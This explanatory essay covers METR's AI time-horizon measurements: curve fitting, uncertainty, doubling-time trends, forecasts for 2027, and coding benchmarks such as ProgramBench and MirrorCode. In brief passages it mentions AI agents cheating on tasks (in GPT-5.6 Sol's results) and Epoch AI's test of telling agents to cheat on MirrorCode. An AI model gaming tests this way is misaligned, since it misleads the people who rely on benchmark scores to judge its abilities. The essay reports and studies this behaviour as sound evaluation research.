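All five models date from 2024 or 2025. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has results for newer models, though Cognition designed the benchmark and also sells a coding agent, Devin. The benchmark builds on criteria that open-source maintainers wrote to judge whether code is fit to merge, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are weighted scores, so 45.5% is not the share of Opus 5.5's patches that a maintainer would accept.

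The benchmark also shows how much the choice of tasks and standards affects comparisons between models. The six models that Cognition compares scored within 8 points of each other on version 1.1, which had smaller tasks and less demanding criteria, but almost 22 points separated the best from the worst on version 2.0.

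## Calculating a time horizon from the results

METR fits a separate curve to each agent's passes and failures and calculates the agent's time horizon from it. The calculation does not use release dates.

### The formula

The curve is easiest to write in terms of odds. If an agent's chance of success is *p*, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a 50% chance, positive above it and negative below. METR's method assumes that log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

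log-odds of success = a − b × log2(t)

Here *t* is the task's human time in minutes, *a* is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and *b* is how much the log-odds drop each time *t* doubles. An agent with a large *b* goes quickly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as tasks get longer.

At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero:

a − b × log2(t) = 0, so t = 2^(a/b)

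At the 80% horizon the odds are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386:

a − b × log2(t) = 1.386, so t = 2^((a − 1.386)/b) = 2^(a/b) / 2^(1.386/b)

The 80% horizon is therefore the 50% horizon divided by 2^(1.386/b). Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models they tested.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient historical example. On the original suite, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a running thread of comments on new results. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve:

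2^(1.386/b) = 137 / 25 = 5.48

1.386 / b = log2(5.48) = 2.454, so b = 0.56

The value of *a* is then *b* × log2(137), or about 4.0. Each doubling of human time cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%.

Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a few months later, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than twice as long. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025) reported. That gives a much flatter curve, with *b* at about 0.41. The two curves predict these chances of success:

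| Human time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 13% | 28% |

On these curves, GPT-5 is slightly more reliable than Opus 4.5 at tasks that take a person less than about 20 minutes. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 was mainly better at long tasks. That may be true, but the formula alone could produce the same pattern. It has only two adjustable numbers per agent, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, and an agent's 80% horizon depends partly on how it did on much harder tasks. METR explained in its January 2026 piece on the method's limits that an agent that gets better at the tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has to flatten to fit the new successes.

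### Fitting the curve and estimating the uncertainty

METR chooses *a* and *b* by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the agent's passes and failures most probable. This method is very sensitive to unexpected results. Each failure adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the curve's predicted chance of failure. The penalty is 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and 6.9 if it predicted a 99.9% chance. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve.

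The fit also has to account for similar tasks. The 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

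To get a confidence interval, METR uses a three-stage bootstrap. It draws task families at random, so that some may appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. Then it fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, and the 95% interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

The interval mostly shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to include. For Opus 4.5, it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January piece, the author wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

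Comparisons between agents are a little more precise than these wide intervals suggest. If the suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, they raise every agent's horizon, so much of the error cancels when we compare two agents. He still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

### What 50% means for a particular task

A 50% success rate could mean that the agent always completes half of the tasks of that length and never completes the rest, or that it completes each task half of the time. GPT-5's results fall between these two cases. It completed roughly a third of the tasks near its horizon in every run, a third in some runs and a third in none. If it had had a 50% chance of completing each task in each run, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

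Across the whole suite, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found that an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. The usual curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

This matters to anyone who plans to let an agent retry after a failure. If attempts were independent coin tosses, a second attempt would raise the chance of success from 50% to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern, a second attempt raises it only to 58%, assuming GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the variable third. Retrying also requires someone to notice that the first attempt failed.

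Many employers would want a success rate closer to 99%. The formula can produce a 99% horizon for any agent, and GPT-5's is about 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures, because measuring them would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR gives the example of a benchmark whose broken tasks limit every agent's score to 98%, which would make every agent's estimated 99% horizon zero.

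### The shape of the curve

Results don't always follow the curve. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a blog post by shash42, gives an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, yet it succeeded almost 60% of the time (±15 points) on tasks that take people one to two hours. It failed every task that takes two to four hours, which lowered the curve for shorter tasks too. Kwa and colleagues also noticed a sudden drop in success between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST ones.

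The obvious remedy is a more flexible curve. METR agrees that one would be better, but says the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters per agent. It also wanted the method to be easy to understand, and to be fast because reproducing its results takes roughly 300,000 fits.

In March 2026, Alexander Barry tested eleven alternative curves in a note on modelling assumptions for METR (2026). Some had thicker tails, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would affect the fit less. Others had no preset overall shape. He left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks, and checked how well it predicted results on the omitted ones.

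The winning formula is even simpler than METR's, because it uses the same *b* for every agent. Its win suggests that estimating a separate slope for each agent adds more noise than information. The drawback is that every agent's 80% horizon becomes the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon adds no information about that particular agent's reliability.

Nguyen and Fithian took this shared slope as their starting point in October 2026, because it beat METR's published method on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. They then relaxed the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time:

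log-odds of success = a − b × f(log2(t))

The function *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining several pieces. It can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but it can't fall. All 26 systems share it, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI in general. Barry had also tried splines, without much success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because he fitted a separate one for each agent.

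They also built a second version with item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In this version, two tasks that take people an hour can differ in difficulty. The method estimates each task's difficulty from the results of every system that attempted it, and *f* gives only the average difficulty at a given human time. It also allows tasks in the same family to be harder or easier than average as a group. It treats repeated runs of one agent on one task as partly redundant, which makes sense given how often they agree.

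In both versions, *f* is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. In that range, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed. An agent whose horizon grows from 4 to 15 minutes has therefore improved only slightly at tasks of any length.

The revision changes the 50% horizons most for six GPT-4-era systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and it moves some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems the curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch is a reason to reconsider the older estimates on the chart but has little effect on recent ones.

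Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. They used four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave the 12 measures. Both new versions beat the shared-slope formula on all 12. The gains look small, since the paper plots several comparisons in thousandths of a point per run. For most individual systems, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the case for the new curves depends on combining the evidence from all 26.

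The second version also gives each system a unitless ability score. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the second version's own time horizons did. METR's formula may be measuring general ability on the suite and attaching a number of hours to it. If so, the ranking of agents would still be useful, but the hours would be less trustworthy, especially around the flat stretch.

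Their analysis takes METR's human times and choice of tasks as given. It also has no data on tasks longer than 30 hours, where the suite ends. Beyond that length, the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten again or become much steeper, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect the change.

The 80% horizons are more disputed than the 50% ones. Jonas Moss refitted METR's data with a different kind of item-response model in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), and thinks the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Barry's alternatives changed Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of about two and its 50% horizon by about 1.5. METR has described the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought", and people who need a reliability standard for real work probably shouldn't give it much weight.

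### Near the ceiling of the suite

The calculation becomes fragile when an agent succeeds on most of the tasks, as Opus 4.6 did. In February 2026, METR first reported the model's 50% horizon as about 14.5 hours. On March 3, it corrected a mistake in the fitting, which lowered the figure to about 12 hours.

The mistake involved regularization, a common precaution that stops a fit from choosing extreme values. METR's software had applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which made every curve too flat. Most of the tasks are much shorter than a strong agent's horizon, so flattening the agent's curve makes it cross 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the horizon. For weak agents, the error tended to understate the horizon. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

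Even the corrected figure is very uncertain. The top of its 95% interval, 66 hours, is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. The five it had never solved provide very little evidence about the limit of its abilities. If an agent passed every run of every task, the formula would give it no finite horizon, because a longer horizon would always fit the data better.

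Because so few hard tasks constrain the curve, results on easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on it. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical agent was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was much steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

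Barry's other changes also moved the estimate a long way:

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (METR's corrected method) | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | roughly 10 to 11 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors and leave out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

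About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them makes little difference to most models' 50% horizons, but Opus 4.6's horizon drops, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. The improvement looks suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Barry points out that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization problems, and the RE-Bench tasks are of this kind. He suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the horizon.

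The adjustment for errors in human times is the least certain figure in the table. When measurements are noisy, the most extreme ones are usually exaggerated, so many of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR lists them. Barry estimates that 80% of METR's expert-estimated times are within a factor of four of the true time. To estimate how these errors affect the horizon, he added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. But in his simulations, doubling the noise sometimes made no difference to the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

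All the figures in the table are lower than METR's 12 hours, but they don't show that METR's estimate is too high. Barry's changes don't add back the failed human attempts that METR drops, and counting those would raise the horizon. All the figures also fall inside METR's interval, although the lowest only just does. Barry thinks the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices of method, and the comparison with and without public tasks supports this.

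On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about figures above 16 hours. By that standard, two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol from the following month are unusable, whichever way of counting cheating one prefers. The suite can show that an agent in this range does well on tasks that take a person about a day, but it can't distinguish an agent that could handle a week's work from one that could handle a month's.

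## Fitting the growth trend across model releases

METR estimates how fast time horizons are growing by plotting them against the models' release dates and fitting a straight line. It includes only models whose horizon was longer than that of every earlier release. The line therefore follows the best agent available at each date, and a small, cheap model that comes out later doesn't pull it down.

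### From a slope to a doubling time

Horizons have grown from seconds to days, so METR works with their logarithms:

log2(H) = c + k × d

Here *H* is the horizon in minutes, *d* is the release date in days, and *k* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*k* days. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, in which the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year.

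Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the growth trend. On the expanded suite, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes.

doublings = log2(320 / 3.5) = 6.51

doubling time = 986 / 6.51 = 151 days

METR's regression on all its records since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days. This is shorter than the doubling time given by a straight line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, because of the models in between. A later version of GPT-4 and then GPT-4o barely improved on the first GPT-4, so they fall well below that line. Including them lowers the start of the regression line and makes it steeper.

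Doubling times calculated from records that are close together vary widely. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 implies a doubling time of 188 days. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, calculated 49 days from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were released 56 days apart. It took this as a sign of a breakthrough at Anthropic, but it used METR's first figure for Opus 4.6, which was later corrected, and the uncertainty about that model is far too large for one pair to show much.

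The table lists the main records. Most of the figures are METR's, but the GPT-2 figure comes from a news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the GPT-5.2 figure comes from the newsletter. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's account of METR's November update.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Suite |
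|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 1.1 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.1 |
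| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 hours | – | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.1, corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – | TH2 |

GPT-2 has only a figure from the original suite because METR would have had to change its current scaffold a lot to run such an old model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol are missing because METR couldn't measure them reliably with the expanded suite. METR also doesn't test every release. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon, so the true list of record-setting models may be slightly different.

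### How the estimates have changed

METR recalculated the doubling time when it expanded the suite in January 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Models in the fit | Original suite | Expanded suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using the original figures for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

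The seven-month doubling time covers the whole period since GPT-2, and later starting dates give shorter estimates. The recent estimates also use few models. Only 11 models in total set records on the expanded suite, compared with 17 on the original.

Replacing some of the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 20%, because the new suite lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. That is a bigger change than any ErnestScribbler got by varying the human times. The new estimate is inside the old one's interval, but this is only limited reassurance. The interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the old one.

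METR's latest figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues, whose November 2026 update extends the trend across both the expanded suite and TH2, the newer suite of much longer tasks. They put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. A 3.6-month doubling time means about tenfold growth a year:

growth in a year = 2^(12/3.6) = 10

The interval includes both shorter January estimates, about 4.3 and 2.9 months. The November figure is therefore good evidence that fast growth continued through 2026, but we can't tell from it whether growth sped up or slowed down during the year.

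But it is hard to reconcile with the seven-month trend. A seven-month doubling time would have raised Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025 to about 17 hours a year later, and a 131-day doubling time would have raised it to about 37 hours. METR counts a working week as roughly 40 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different and, as Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

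### One exponential or two?

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it compared a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential for the models released since 2019. The straight line adds the same number of hours every year, and the hyperbola rises to infinity at a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR also rejects the logistic curve, an S shape that begins like an exponential and later levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. If all the data come from the early part of an S, very small changes in them can move the predicted plateau enormously.

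This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of where the plateau is, but it doesn't show that the growth rate has been constant. METR also ran the comparison before most of the recent models existed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more thoroughly, using four measures of AI progress: METR's horizons; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; an index of math results; and results from the coding benchmark WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to the data up to some date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This is much more useful to a forecaster than checking how well a curve fits past data.

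Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on METR's horizons, the ECI and the math index. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. The trend jumped when they arrived, and their line was two to three times as steep as the other. For METR's horizons, this means one exponential followed by a faster one.

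Looking only at record-setting models could exaggerate the speed-up if companies began to release models more often. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with only the main numbered releases, and again with a value for every day, and reached the same broad conclusions. But several curves that keep accelerating fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the analysis can't precisely determine the current growth rate.

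The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for this format. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures mostly cover programming and math, where a program can check the answer. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that needs a human judge.

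### Will growth slow down?

The most likely cause of the faster trend is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. Some forecasters argue that relying on it also limits how long the fast trend can last. Companies at first used only a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it tenfold without adding much to their total costs. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole computing budget. In early 2026, these forecasters expected growth to slow that year or the next and return to a seven-month doubling time.

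The November estimate shows no sign of this yet, although a line fitted to several years of records would be slow to reveal a recent change. Even a temporary speed-up has a lasting effect, because two years at a 3.5-month doubling time make horizons about ten times as long as two years at seven months would.

*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that the curve's inflection point, after which gains get smaller, has already passed. It also proposes a model that separates basic abilities from reasoning.

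Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that every exponential eventually levels off, but rarely at the exact moment someone analyzes it. The next model released didn't fit the predicted slowdown, and results since then have fit the S-shaped forecast even less well. An inflection point could still come at any time, but nothing in METR's results points to one now.

### Could growth keep speeding up?

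One mostly conceptual argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially is that an AI able to do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. METR considers this a good argument. Supporters add that projects of several months require much the same skills as projects of several years, so later doublings should be easier.

But training also gets harder as tasks get longer. A model learning to do eight-month projects might need more than two months for a single practice attempt, which makes a two-month doubling time hard to imagine. METR also warns that forecasts are very sensitive to how sharply growth accelerates, and there is little data on this. In a reply to the AI researcher Jacob Hilton, a member of a team that forecasts AI timelines agreed that the results so far do little to distinguish an accelerating curve from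 an exponential. The team includes an accelerating curve mainly for conceptual reasons.

Another argument is that AI now helps to build better AI. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

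In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) quote METR's guess that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and all of them brought their forecasts forward as a result. However, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

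The 1.9-fold figure also comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. If growth in time horizons had sped up as much, their doubling time would have fallen from about three months to a month and a half, well below the 3.6 months that METR estimated in November. METR's estimate also covers other companies' models, which may explain part of the gap. But so far there is little evidence in the horizon data that growth has sped up again since reasoning models arrived.

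Forecasts that assume accelerating growth can quickly overshoot. In early 2026, *AGI Progress Journal* calculated that the doubling time was already 77 days and shrinking, and expected horizons of 60 hours by July. In November, the best models' horizons were still about one working week.

### What each curve predicts for 2027

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four curves to METR's results: one with a constant doubling time, two that accelerate in different ways, and one that levels off. All four fitted equally well but gave very different forecasts. With a constant doubling time, horizons reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. With one of the accelerating curves, that range starts in mid-2028.

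One reply was that the older results, back to GPT-2, probably rule out some of these shapes and leave a constant doubling time or a slight acceleration as the best candidates. Moss has since added an analysis that combines the old and new results. However, the older data are not decisive, because they include only three models from before 2023.

The table shows the practical differences more clearly by applying each kind of growth for one year, starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

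| Growth after November 2026 | Increase in a year | 50% horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off, with the inflection point now or earlier | less than 2 times | at most about 75 hours (0.4 person-months) |
| Returns at once to the 2019–2025 trend (196 days) | 3.6 times | about 145 hours (0.9 person-months) |
| Slows steadily to a seven-month doubling time by the end of the year | 5.7 times | about 230 hours (1.4 person-months) |
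| Continues at 3.6 months | 10 times | about 400 hours (2.4 person-months) |
| Speeds up, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 14 times | about 580 hours (3.5 person-months) |

The 10% in the last row is only an illustration. The limit in the first row assumes a symmetrical S-curve, on which growth slows after the inflection point. Horizons grew by about 35 hours in the past year, so if the curve has reached its inflection point, they can't grow by more than that in the next year.

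A year of new results could distinguish a plateau from continued fast growth, but probably couldn't distinguish between the last two rows. Those rows differ by a factor of only 1.4, while the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom. Anyone planning for the next year can therefore mostly ignore the choice between a steady exponential and an accelerating one, though it matters a great deal for forecasts several years ahead.

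### Going past the ceiling with a capabilities index

After the best models passed the expanded suite's 16-hour ceiling, forecasters needed another way to continue the trend, and many used the ECI. Like the second of Nguyen and Fithian's models, the ECI uses item-response theory, but it applies the theory to a large collection of benchmark scores. Because it isn't tied to human time, it can combine many kinds of benchmark, including ones hard enough for the newest models. It gives each model a score without a unit, such as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

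The simplest way to convert points to hours is to take the models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon, and extend the line to newer models. Suppose that, among the models with both, every 5 points go with one doubling. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, so a model with 175 points would be five doublings ahead:

horizon = 214 × 2^(25/5) = 6,848 minutes, or about 114 hours

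The estimate is 271 hours if a doubling takes 4 points and 64 hours if it takes 6. A small error in the slope therefore produces a fourfold range, and the range widens the further the new model is from those METR has measured.

The line may also bend. The relationship between human time and difficulty bends even within METR's suite, and it can be much weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian point to earlier work by METR on video understanding, where human time poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed, and to a similar finding for a broad range of economically useful tasks. A model can gain ECI points by getting better at math, with no change in the length of software project it can complete.

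If Lewis is right that no measure of capability has equal units, there is no particular reason to expect each doubling to take the same number of points at 170 as at 140. The same objection applies to the dispute over the curve's shape, since the same growth can be steady on one scale and accelerating on another.

The conversion can be roughly checked against METR's tests on longer tasks. Naam reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, 2026, from ECI scores. In METR's 2025 paper, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If that ratio still holds, the index implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, about three to four times the working week that METR reported in November from the longer tasks.

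## Testing agents on building whole programs

METR had to build its longest tasks itself, but designers can create very large tasks with less work by using existing software. A designer can take an existing program, hide its source code, and have an agent build an equivalent from scratch. The designer then runs both programs on the same inputs to check whether they behave the same way. A published standard, such as the definition of a file format, can replace the original program if the designer writes tests for it.

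Scoring only a program's behavior leaves the agent free to choose its own design. Commit0, an earlier benchmark from 2024, allowed much less freedom. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 54 Python libraries with the contents of every function and class erased for a model to fill in. The score was the share of the library's own tests that passed. Because those tests expected the original functions and classes, a model couldn't reorganize the code, and most design decisions had already been made.

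### How the benchmarks work

ProgramBench has 200 tasks, all based on open-source programs. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest include the database SQLite, the PHP interpreter, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The agent can run the original program but can't read its code or access the internet. It can write its own version in any language. Yang and colleagues compare running the program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a particular option.

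Yang and colleagues had another agent write the tests by exploring each program's source code and recording how the program responded to many different inputs. One test for the compression tool zstd compresses a file, changes a single byte, and checks that the tool detects the damage. The agent kept adding tests to reach more of the code, and on average the finished tests ran about 80% of a program's lines. They threw out any test that the original program didn't pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. That left about 249,000 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

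MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, has only 25 programs but gives agents more help and much more time. The agent sees some of the tests and can check its code against them at any time. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of expected outputs. Scoring takes place on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current scaffold.

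MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. According to Epoch AI's overview of the benchmark, *MirrorCode*, many other benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without human help.

Two benchmarks from February 2026 give agents written documents to start from instead of a working program. In *SWE-AGI* (2026), agents follow a specification to write programs in MoonBit, a fairly new programming language. Its recommended measures include how long an agent takes to submit a version that passes private tests. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents requirements for projects in eight categories. An online judge, the kind of automatic grader used in programming contests, tests the result, and a language model helps review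 the code.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent has | What counts as success | First results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 200 programs | The program to run and its documentation | Passing every hidden test | Nine models solved none |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs | The program to run, its documentation and about two-thirds of the tests | Passing every test, visible and hidden | Best model scored 56% |
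| ProjDevBench | 20 problems | Written requirements | Acceptance by the online judge, with a separate code review | Six agents had an overall acceptance rate of 27% |

Claude Opus 4.7 performed best on MirrorCode, though The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the most complex tasks. The benchmark's designers, quoted in Import AI (2026), think leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Epoch AI's current leaderboard isn't comparable with these first results because it leaves out the small programs and gives each attempt up to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

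On ProgramBench, the same programs tend to be hard for different models. All the models score higher on small command-line tools, such as the file browser nnn, than on FFmpeg or PHP. This suggests that difficulty depends largely on the program rather than the particular model, which is encouraging for measuring the size of task that agents can complete.

### Why one model scored 0% and 56%

Opus 4.7 scored 0% on ProgramBench in May 2026 and 56% on MirrorCode in June, although both benchmarks require a program to pass every test. MirrorCode's visible tests probably explain part of the gap, because they show an agent what it still has to fix. The choice of programs may also matter. Yang and colleagues note that MirrorCode's designers picked four programs for an early version that seemed feasible for a human engineer to rebuild. ProgramBench's designers didn't choose programs this way.

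The agents on ProgramBench also stopped early. Runs cost an average of $3.81 per task for Opus 4.7 and 33 cents for GPT-5.4. Agents submitted their work on their own in 98% of runs, so the six-hour limit rarely mattered. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in about 40% of runs it never changed a file after creating it. The scaffold was deliberately minimal and did little to keep an agent working, so the scores of zero don't show what these models could have built if they had kept going.

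Anthropic later gave its agents more chances to continue. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the agent worked on each ProgramBench task in five sessions. Each session started from the code that the previous one had left, with up to a million new tokens of context. Opus 5 passed an average of 83% of the hidden tests after the first session and 93% after the fifth. Claude Mythos 5 also reached 93%. (Teams of agents reached a given score faster than a single agent, but used more tokens.)

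### Every test or a share of them

The 0% from May is the share of programs that passed every test, and the 93% from July is the average share of tests passed, so comparing them directly doesn't show how much agents improved. An agent that passes 93% of a program's 770 tests still fails 54 of them. An average of 93% could include many programs that passed every test or very few.

The choice of rule had a large effect even within a single set of results. Within a week of the paper's publication, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a ProgramBench task. It did so at two levels of reasoning effort, choosing C at one and Python at the other. On the official leaderboard (ProgramBench, 2026), GPT-5.5 had fully solved one program (0.5% of the tasks) and had passed at least 95% of the tests on 27 programs (13.5%).

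Yang and colleagues use the share of tests passed only to compare models. They warn that this share doesn't reliably match the share of features that work, and that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. Someone replacing a database would care a great deal about one failed test if it meant the new version sometimes lost data.

Requiring programs to pass every test can be too strict, however. The best AI-written versions of gotree, a bioinformatics program in MirrorCode, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI acknowledges that these versions don't strictly solve the task, but considers them nearly perfect.

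The strict rule also makes a score depend on how many tests the designers write. Suppose a program has a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent:

chance of passing all 224 tests = 0.999^224 = 80%

chance of passing all 2,001 tests = 0.999^2001 = 14%

In practice, one missing feature can break several tests, so failures come in groups and the difference will usually be smaller. But ProgramBench has between 224 and 14,645 tests per program, and a program with more tests has more ways to fail. A useful report would therefore give the share of programs that pass every test and the share that pass at least 95%, and describe the effects of the remaining failures.

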